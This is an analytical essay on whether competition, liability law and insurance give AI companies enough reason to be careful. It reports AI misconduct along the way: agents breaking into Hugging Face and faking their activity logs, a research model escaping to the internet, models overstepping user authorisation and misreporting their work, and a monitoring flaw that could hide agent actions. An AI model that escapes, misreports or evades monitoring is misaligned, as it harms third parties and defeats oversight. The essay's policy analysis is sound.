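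Customers can change several of these numbers. If they pay less for a rushed product when a careful one is on sale, the 12 might fall to 8. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will be too. If the careful company also picks up some of the disappointed customers, so that the 2 rises to 3, that threshold falls to one in three. Regulation and liability also change these numbers by making rushing more expensive.

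Trust can grow or collapse quickly, because a company that sees its rival being careful has more reason to be careful itself. Real companies also interact repeatedly, so they can match a rival's care and retaliate when it breaks an agreement. This makes cooperation easier than in a single round. Close competition makes cooperation harder, since a small cut in safety work may be enough to take the lead.

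Companies in other industries have tried to police themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice, and Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme for chemical companies. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful penalties.

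The whole argument depends on the first company having an advantage, and Askell and colleagues warn that this advantage may be weak or absent. An early company can win customers who find switching troublesome, and can hire scarce researchers before others do. But a later one can copy the early company's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clear. Some economists think coming later is often better. If so, an AI company would lose much less by taking another two months to test.

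AI development may also have no finish line, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead indefinitely, as they do in many industries. Much of today's business market looks like this, since large companies often use several families of models and the lead on coding tests can change hands within weeks. When customers can switch this easily, a head start is worth less, but a delay is also more damaging, because a company that falls behind can lose orders within a month.

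### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said in a podcast interview that the company was under an "incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than others (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). He had earlier said that if Anthropic stood aside, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

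Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and Amodei spoke of trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. An analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that investors were desperate for a return on the billions they had put into AI. So the pressure to keep up comes from investors as well as from customers who might leave, and investors can apply it even when customers are satisfied.

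A week after that article, on 24 February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy sets out the safeguards the company will require as its models become more dangerous. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

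The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, because if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies could end up with the most advanced systems. But the change is hard to reconcile with the market theory. If customers reliably rewarded caution, a company known for safety could expect to gain business by pausing, even without a lead.

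### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

The events of the following summer suggest the opposite. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, though smaller-scale training and tests continued. OpenAI wrote that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

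OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it describes. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. If that applied to a whole training run, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks on the same chips.

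In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access and used teams of its own AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed.

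OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. In late September it said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what the user had authorised or at telling the user what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work. At the end of August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

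| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some training | The intrusion into Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs |
| Paused training of its most capable models | A research model's internet access in September | Until 1 October |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Problems with keeping to its instructions and reporting its work | Scrapped, with a successor nearly two months later |

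These decisions are evidence against the bleakest version of the racing argument. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing closely for the same business customers, yet both gave up some time. But the pauses were short. OpenAI's lasted weeks, while the common rule in Gan's scenario adds 51 months to the companies' schedule.

### Customers, regulators, staff or the company's own judgement

Customers had little to do with the summer pause, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. The intrusion hurt another company, and the September incident happened inside OpenAI's research systems. Few customers could have detected either event, so most could only have reacted to the news.

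GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case for the market theory. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy up a spreadsheet doesn't want it to send emails or claim to have finished when it hasn't. Customers would soon have noticed both faults, so OpenAI had a reason to hold the model back even if it cared only about profit.

Regulators and the public were paying attention, and Axios describes increased scrutiny of OpenAI and other leading developers after a series of escapes during testing. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it is pausing training and holding back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. It presented the pauses as its own decisions.

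A company's own judgement can include fear of regulators, lawsuits or more humiliating news coverage. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the next year, so another break-in could have been extremely expensive. Its employees may also have argued for the pauses. Outsiders can't separate these motives, which makes it harder to predict what the company will do next. A pause that depends on fear of a scandal may end when newspapers lose interest. If the pause depends on a published standard, critics can at least hold the company to that standard.

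The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why the end of a delay needs as much attention as its beginning. OpenAI released the model a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut and said it outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had reasons not to wait much longer, though the timing may be a coincidence.

According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The quoted comparison leaves out the scrapped GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was better or worse than that model. Still, OpenAI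 scrapped GPT-6.1 partly because it reported poorly to users, and its replacement did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related measure.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, had also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. A customer deciding whether to renew a subscription in October could have learned about the pause, but had no way to know whether the company had used the time well.

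### The race to the top

Many people who work on AI safety hope that competition can spread good practice. In a "race to the top", a successful, careful company develops a safety measure and shows that it works without ruining the business. Its rivals then adopt the measure because customers, employees or the public begin to expect it. On this view, a careful company has to compete hard to do any good, because it would have much less influence if it fell out of the race.

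Karnofsky made a version of this argument when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. By then he worked at Anthropic, and he told listeners he wasn't a neutral party. He thinks AI companies could do many things to reduce danger cheaply enough to stay competitive. If a leading company works out how to do them, others may copy it.

Karnofsky's example comes from farming. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped start, paid for campaigns that asked grocers and fast food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. A company facing ten protesters often found it easier to promise than to argue, and once a few had promised, others soon followed. Karnofsky estimates that companies kept perhaps half or more of their promises. He considers this the foundation's most successful programme, although a law would have achieved more wherever one could be passed.

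The campaigns worked because the improvement was cheap. The hens weren't customers, so the pressure came from protesters who threatened the companies with bad publicity. Both points apply to AI. A rival may readily copy a test that takes an afternoon, but it will think harder about monitoring that adds 20% to its computing needs. A race to the top can also begin without customer demand, and then it isn't evidence for the market theory.

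Karnofsky also rejects the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company wishes it could slow down and hurries only because the others do. He thinks this explains almost nothing about AI, because too many of the companies don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the dangers, and some may not care. He expects that if Anthropic left the race, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry.

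In the example with two companies, each preferred the 10 it got when both were careful to the 4 it got when both rushed. A company that dismisses the danger might prefer that both rush. It would then gain nothing from an agreement, however much it trusted its rival, so building trust wouldn't help. Gan's model gives slightly more reason for hope about what one company can achieve by slowing down. When one company slows, its rivals slow too, but only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

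Events since the interview fit Karnofsky's picture less well. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development, which is what companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma would say. Companies give up little by saying this, especially if they expect no agreement. But OpenAI did give something up by delaying, so at least one of the leaders seems willing to lose some speed. Some companies may also be caught in the dilemma while others simply want to win. In that case, the companies that want to win could overtake those that agreed to slow down.

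Competition won't necessarily keep AI friendly even if companies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level unless government policy plays an important role and everyone has to follow the same rules. He wants companies to adopt cheap measures because they would improve a bad situation, without claiming that they would fix it.

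### Volkswagen, Boeing and the survival of corner-cutters

The case for a race to the top is weaker if careless companies often survive. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page by campaigners against the race to build superintelligence, argues that they do. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the page attributes them to flight control flaws that managers knew about and played down. Both companies paid heavily and damaged their reputations, but both are still giants in very competitive industries.

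The page attributes both cases to pressure to get good products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors. It adds the case of xAI, which won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, around the time it released a pornographic anime companion and news reports said its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler. The contract shows that a spectacular public failure needn't put off a large customer.

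These examples are good evidence that a company can cut corners and survive, but weaker evidence that doing so pays. Volkswagen and Boeing might be richer today if they had been honest. They were also enormous before their scandals, with factories and long-standing customers that a young AI company doesn't have. And anyone looking for famous companies with scandals will tend to overlook the ones that went bankrupt.

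Boeing's industry is also one of the best examples of safety under competition. Airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely, yet flying is extraordinarily safe. Regulators deserve much of the credit, so competition alone didn't produce this safety, but it clearly hasn't prevented it. Restaurants in Los Angeles improved their hygiene scores when customers could see the scores in the window.

Volkswagen's buyers could drive their cars for years without noticing the extra fumes, and passengers boarding a 737 MAX had no way to inspect its software. Volkswagen and Boeing saved time and money by selling products with faults that customers couldn't see, so a more honest competitor had no visible advantage to advertise.

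## What law and insurance must add

Many defenders of the market theory, including Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett, have in mind competition constrained by law. Their version is more believable than one that relies on customers alone, but it also requires somebody to notice the harm, prove who caused it, and collect from a company that still has money.

### What each tool repairs

Law can change a company's choices in several ways, and each makes up for a different weakness of the market.

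| Tool | What it changes | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Buyers can see more of what they are paying for | Honest reports, and buyers who care about what they learn |
| Liability | Sellers pay for harm to other people | Victims who can prove their case, and sellers who can pay |
| Insurance | A danger costs the seller money every year, before any accident | Insurers who can estimate the risk and keep watch on the seller |
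| Common rules | Every competitor bears the cost of the same safeguard | A regulator who knows what to require and can enforce it |

The safeguard discussed earlier costs a company $2 million a year and prevents $0.5 million of harm to customers and $5 million of harm to others. Even if disclosure rules let customers know exactly what they stood to lose, they would pay only $0.5 million for the safeguard unless they cared about the harm to others. A rule that made every company add it would work at once, because no rival could leave it out and charge less. But the regulator would have to know that the safeguard exists and is worth its cost. Requiring a safeguard that had the same benefits but cost $7 million a year would waste $1.5 million a year.

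Liability leaves that judgement to the company, which usually knows more about its own product. The company compares the cost of the safeguard with the damages it would otherwise expect to pay.

### A 30% chance of paying

Let *p* be the probability that the seller pays for the harm it does to third parties. In millions of dollars, the safeguard saves the seller 0.5 through its customers and 5*p* through the courts, so the seller buys it when

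*0.5 + 5p ≥ 2*, which simplifies to *p ≥ 0.3*.

Even if the courts failed seven victims in ten, the company would still add the safeguard. If the same protection cost $4 million, *p* would have to be at least 0.7. Weak courts can therefore get companies to take cheap precautions but not expensive ones that are also worth having.

Even 30% can be hard to reach, because several things must happen before a seller pays. The table shows their chances multiplied together, using invented figures.

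| | Victim traces the harm to the company | Law allows the claim | Victim proves it | Share the company can pay | *p* | Value of the safeguard to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 80% | 60% | 100% | 0.24 | $1.7 million |
| Proof becomes easier | 50% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0.32 | $2.1 million |
| Proof is easier, but the law blocks more claims | 50% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 0.16 | $1.3 million |
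| Proof is easier, but the company can pay only half | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.16 | $1.3 million |

No single step looks hopeless at the starting point, but the company still leaves the safeguard out. Only the change in the second row leads it to pay for the safeguard.

### Proof, immunity and empty pockets

The man who received a debt collector's calls by mistake knows who called him, but a woman whose job application was rejected by an AI system may not know that a machine read it, let alone why it rejected her. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many legal scholars think victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect, because nobody can see how the system reached its decision. Going to court also takes legal knowledge and money, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that people who get bad advice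 from an AI lawyer often turned to it because they lacked both.

Ramakrishnan (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) suggests that if a model does something that would be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it, such as tricking someone out of their savings, courts should let the victim's case reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Courts already treat some malfunctioning products this way.

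The law may block a victim's claim even when the evidence is good. Companies often use contracts to limit what they owe their customers, although these contracts can't bind people who never signed them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, say it is unclear whether this covers a chatbot's false statements, since the model draws on other people's writing but composes the answer itself.

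Sometimes the person most at fault has no money. Suppose a fraudster uses an AI agent to steal $1 million, and a jury finds him 80% responsible and the careless company that supplied the agent 20%. If each defendant owes only his own share and the fraudster is broke, the victim gets $200,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1 million from the company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) used mock jurors to test whether sympathy for the victim would lead jurors to blame an innocent company that could pay, and concluded that this is unlikely. The paper recommends joint and several liability for careless suppliers and users of generative AI, but acknowledges that the rule could slow down smaller firms.

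Bankruptcy is a harder problem. Suppose the $5 million of yearly harm to others comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion disaster. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $1 million a year. Its *p* can't exceed 0.2 even if the courts never make a mistake, so it leaves the safeguard out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that limited assets weaken companies' incentives in this way. A poor company may have one reason to take extra care, because it might have lost the money it spends on prevention in court anyway. But this matters little when the accident is very unlikely.

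### Who should pay when a doctor trusts the machine

Liability also has to fall on somebody who can prevent the harm. De Chiara and colleagues consider a doctor who asks an AI system whether to operate. The system may be wrong, and she can spend time checking its answer. The developer can spend money on making the system more accurate, but the doctor can't see how much the developer has spent.

If a doctor is liable for mistakes made using an AI system, she has good reason to check its output, but the developer has little reason to improve a quality she can't observe. Making the developer liable leads it to work harder on accuracy, but the doctor then checks less because someone else will pay for a mistake. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable is better only when her checking is crucial. Once the system is accurate enough not to need her supervision, the developer should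 be liable.

Improvements in AI can temporarily make outcomes worse, because the doctor may stop checking a somewhat better system while her checks would still be worthwhile. The model includes her concern for her patients and her reputation, so this can happen even to a conscientious doctor in a competitive profession.

### The quarrel over product liability

Lawsuits are an expensive way to make products safer. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar injured customers receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. For the few widely sold products that researchers had studied, liability had produced no measurable gain in safety. Many victims also have insurance that covers some of their losses. Market forces and regulation already make these products safer, so Polinsky and Shavell count only the extra safety that lawsuits add, and they doubt it is worth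 the cost.

Goldberg and Zipursky call this evidence "surprisingly scant". In their view, a few stories about falling sales and some inconclusive studies can't justify abolishing a body of law, and hardly any law could pass a test requiring statistical proof of its benefits. The proposal would also remove ordinary negligence claims against the makers of widely sold products, not only the stricter rules that American courts adopted in the 1960s.

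Their other objection is that a person wrongfully injured by a company should be able to hold it to account, even if the lawsuit makes nobody safer. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately left fairness out of their calculation, and they defended their doubts about product liability in a 2010 rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

Economists have since found more reasons to doubt that the market can replace liability. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, notes that health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so people have less financial reason to demand safer ones. Polinsky and Shavell saw this insurance as a partial substitute for lawsuits, but it also weakens the market pressure they were counting on. Logue would make companies pay for physical injuries from AI whether or not they were at fault. In his review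 of the economic research, Trout reports that a firm's concern for its reputation does less for safety as competition increases, so more competitors may not mean safer products.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument also offers AI companies less protection than it might seem to. It relies partly on regulation, and most rules for advanced AI are new. It covers only harm to customers, and they think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers. So one could accept their argument about customers and still want OpenAI to pay for damage to Hugging Face.

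Stricter liability can discourage safety features if courts define a defect badly. Suppose a chatbot has a filter that blocks 99 dangerous answers in 100. If courts treat the hundredth as a malfunction because the filter didn't do what its designers intended, the company may owe damages that a rival with no filter would escape. Geistfeld calls this the perfection tax in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026). He would instead ask whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. That test would leave the company with a reason to install the filter.

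### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in making AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to show that the producer was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows it is likely.

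A change of this kind raised *p* from 0.24 to 0.32 in the invented example. But in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, de Boiscuillé (2026) argues that the directive only partly solves the problems of proof. The directive also covers only some losses, such as injury and damage to private property, and only individuals can use it. A company would need another legal basis for its claim if somebody else's AI agents broke into its servers. The EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have presumed fault for a wider range of damage.

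The EU's AI Act applies before anyone sues, and requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, enough to pay for the safeguard in the example many times over.

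Americans harmed by AI mostly have to rely on general tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, and AI companies dispute how it applies to them. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, published by a campaign group that wants stricter rules, Tsalidis (2026) says developers argue that state product liability laws don't cover their models. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes lawsuits by families of children who took their own lives after talking to chatbots. The families say the companies failed to provide adequate warnings or safeguards.

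The best-known of these cases concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died after using a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let his mother's main claims go ahead and accepted that the app could count as a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI on similar grounds in August 2025. These cases can make companies more careful even without a final judgment, but they give later families little guidance on how to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

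*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that general law is enough without special rules for AI, and that heavier penalties for using AI would discourage adoption and favour large companies over startups. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during a test and defrauded people. He objects to making developers liable for what their customers do with a model, because judges and juries would then decide what counts as careful development. By that standard, the Hugging Face intrusion is one of the easiest cases for liability and a customer's scam email one of the hardest.

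### What insurance can and cannot price

Insurance can help with the disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. If an insurer covered the whole $5 billion, it would charge about $5 million a year for a one-in-a-thousand risk, ignoring its own expenses, and almost nothing once the company added the safeguard. The company would then be willing to spend $2 million on the safeguard to avoid the premium.

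But it wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose only $1 million a year because victims would bear the rest, so it has little reason to pay $5 million for coverage. Governments therefore have to require the insurance, and Trout reports that similar requirements have improved environmental safety.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company has less reason to prevent an accident if it knows somebody else will pay for it. Insurers can respond by making the company pay part of each claim, inspecting its work, raising its premium or refusing to cover it. Car insurers have also jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. Buyers can use those ratings too, so insurance can supply some of the safety information that the market lacks.

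Trout also gives less encouraging examples. Some insurers have charged too little to win business, and others have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. An insurer competing for AI companies faces much the same temptation as a New York garage competing for drivers with dirty cars. Trout's preferred solution for AI is a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures, which would cover a few major developers against catastrophes. He would also bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement with an insurer they own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his plan calls for a monopoly created by law rather than competition among insurers.

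Ordinary insurers have been cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Specialists such as Munich Re sell cover for some AI failures. A business can therefore insure against a chatbot misquoting a price much more easily than a developer can insure against a disaster. Trout says policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. They also can't cover deliberate crimes by the policyholder, and Trout concedes that they "will never replace the police".

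### Hanson's liability for runaway AI

AI safety researchers worry most about a system that suddenly improves itself and escapes human control. Hanson expects many near misses for every catastrophe of this kind, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, or one that breaks free but can't do much damage. He proposes making owners pay extra when an AI hurts somebody in a near miss, with larger penalties the closer the incident came to catastrophe.

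His formula multiplies the damages once for each warning sign that contributed to the harm. There are eight signs, including self-improvement, intentional deception and negligent monitoring by the owner. If each sign doubled the damages, the owner would owe $80 million for a $10 million harm involving three of them. The intrusion into Hugging Face would be a natural test of the formula, because the direct damage was limited but the agents' behaviour suggested that something much worse was possible.

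Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes a similar proposal, using the hypothetical example of an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial because honest recruitment has failed. The company would compensate the people who were misled and pay punitive damages for the larger catastrophe the system might have caused.

Critics of Hanson's idea point out that nobody can sue after human extinction. His proposal addresses this by adding extra damages to smaller accidents with the same causes. But those damages apply only if somebody has been harmed, so nobody could claim them if an AI tried to seize power and failed without hurting anyone. The proposal also depends on near misses coming first, and an AI that waited until it was sure of success would produce none. And if the penalties are large enough to deter a trillion-dollar company, smaller developers may be unable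 to get insurance at all, so the law could effectively ban them.

The proposal could still do some good. A developer who wrongly thinks extinction is impossible may take a $10 billion penalty seriously, and the precautions that prevent a smaller accident may also prevent extinction.

Economic theory supports a modest version of this hope. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model products such as self-driving cars that can cause ordinary accidents and, very rarely, harm too large for any company to pay for. They find that charging a company more than the cost of ordinary accidents can benefit society, because it discourages the company from giving the AI too much autonomy. When one research programme reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the ideal result.

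Penalties for smaller accidents don't give a company enough reason to reduce an extreme risk when it can direct research specifically at that risk, because it gains too little from preventing a disaster for which it could never fully pay. In the published version of their paper, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability. This result is theoretical, but it sets a sensible limit on Hanson's approach. Penalties for smaller accidents can make AI safer in general, but the rarest and worst dangers need rules that apply beforehand.

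### Learning from failures

Customers leave and victims sue after something has gone wrong. Reacting afterwards can work very well, as it did with the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. The mistake was visible, OpenAI withdrew the update before it did much damage, and everyone was still there to learn from it.

Markets and courts depend on failures like that one, where people notice the damage and it is small enough that correcting the fault afterward still helps.

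Governments have tried to address the second problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds large gaps in these rules. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by results such as death, disruption to critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. A literal reading would exclude the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts. The Act also may not cover a model that a company never puts on the market.

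OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to European regulators, but not an incident two months earlier in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. California's law has similar gaps. According to the Institute for Law & AI, three of its four kinds of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has happened, and one of those three covers only disasters with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The institute wants developers to report any escape from their controls, whether or not it hurts anyone. Regulators could then learn from near misses, and perhaps insurers could too if the reports reached them.

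Courts also need reliable evidence. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked the records of their own activity. Investigators still worked out much of what had happened, but a more capable system might leave less for them to find. Hanson compares a misbehaving AI to a dishonest manager, whose emails investigators can read and whose colleagues they can question. They would have much more trouble with an AI if it could rewrite its own records and the other agents they questioned were copies of it.

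Regulators can act before anyone is harmed by requiring tests, secure computer systems and outside audits before a model leaves the laboratory. But they can demand the wrong test, and a model that detects a test can pass it without being safe. Regulators also usually learn from accidents, as they did in aviation. Acting early gives them a better chance of preventing the first disaster, provided they can work out what to look for.

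### Whether commercial pressure continues

Barnett's argument about who shapes AI's values works only if customers and regulators keep their influence as AI becomes more capable.

So far he has been right about the products. Companies still sell their systems to millions of people, compete for the same business customers and change their models when users complain. The courts have begun to treat chatbots like other products, and the EU has new powers over their makers. Making an assistant more capable does not automatically free its seller from these pressures.

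But gradual progress can still end the pressure. If a company is worth $1 trillion and its systems could do at most $1 billion of damage, a court could make it pay in full. If the possible damage doubles every year while the company's value stays the same, the worst case slightly exceeds the company's value after ten years and reaches about $16 trillion after fourteen. The company could then pay only 6% of the damage. The threat of damages would have lost most of its force for the worst accidents, even without a sudden jump in capability or a change in the law.

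Customers' influence can also fade gradually. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so no buyer could have rejected it. If companies use more of their best systems for their own research, a growing share of the most capable AI will have no customers. Barnett could reply that research models eventually become products, so a company that builds them badly will sell worse products later. That gives the company a reason to care about faults that survive until release, but not about what a model does to other people's computers before then.

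If successful developers become as rich and politically powerful as Barnett concedes they might, the other half of his theory, which relies on law, also weakens. A company that can help write the rules, or that a government can't risk letting fail, has less to fear from regulators and courts than an ordinary company. AI could also shift power away from governments, which can enforce judgments only if they are stronger than the companies they regulate.

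His assumption therefore looks strongest for the assistants people buy and weakest for the systems companies run themselves. One practical test is how long a company's best internal model takes to reach customers. If it takes a few months, their complaints can still affect how the company builds the next one. If the company keeps its best model to itself for years, its customers will be judging a system that has little to do with the one that could cause the most harm.
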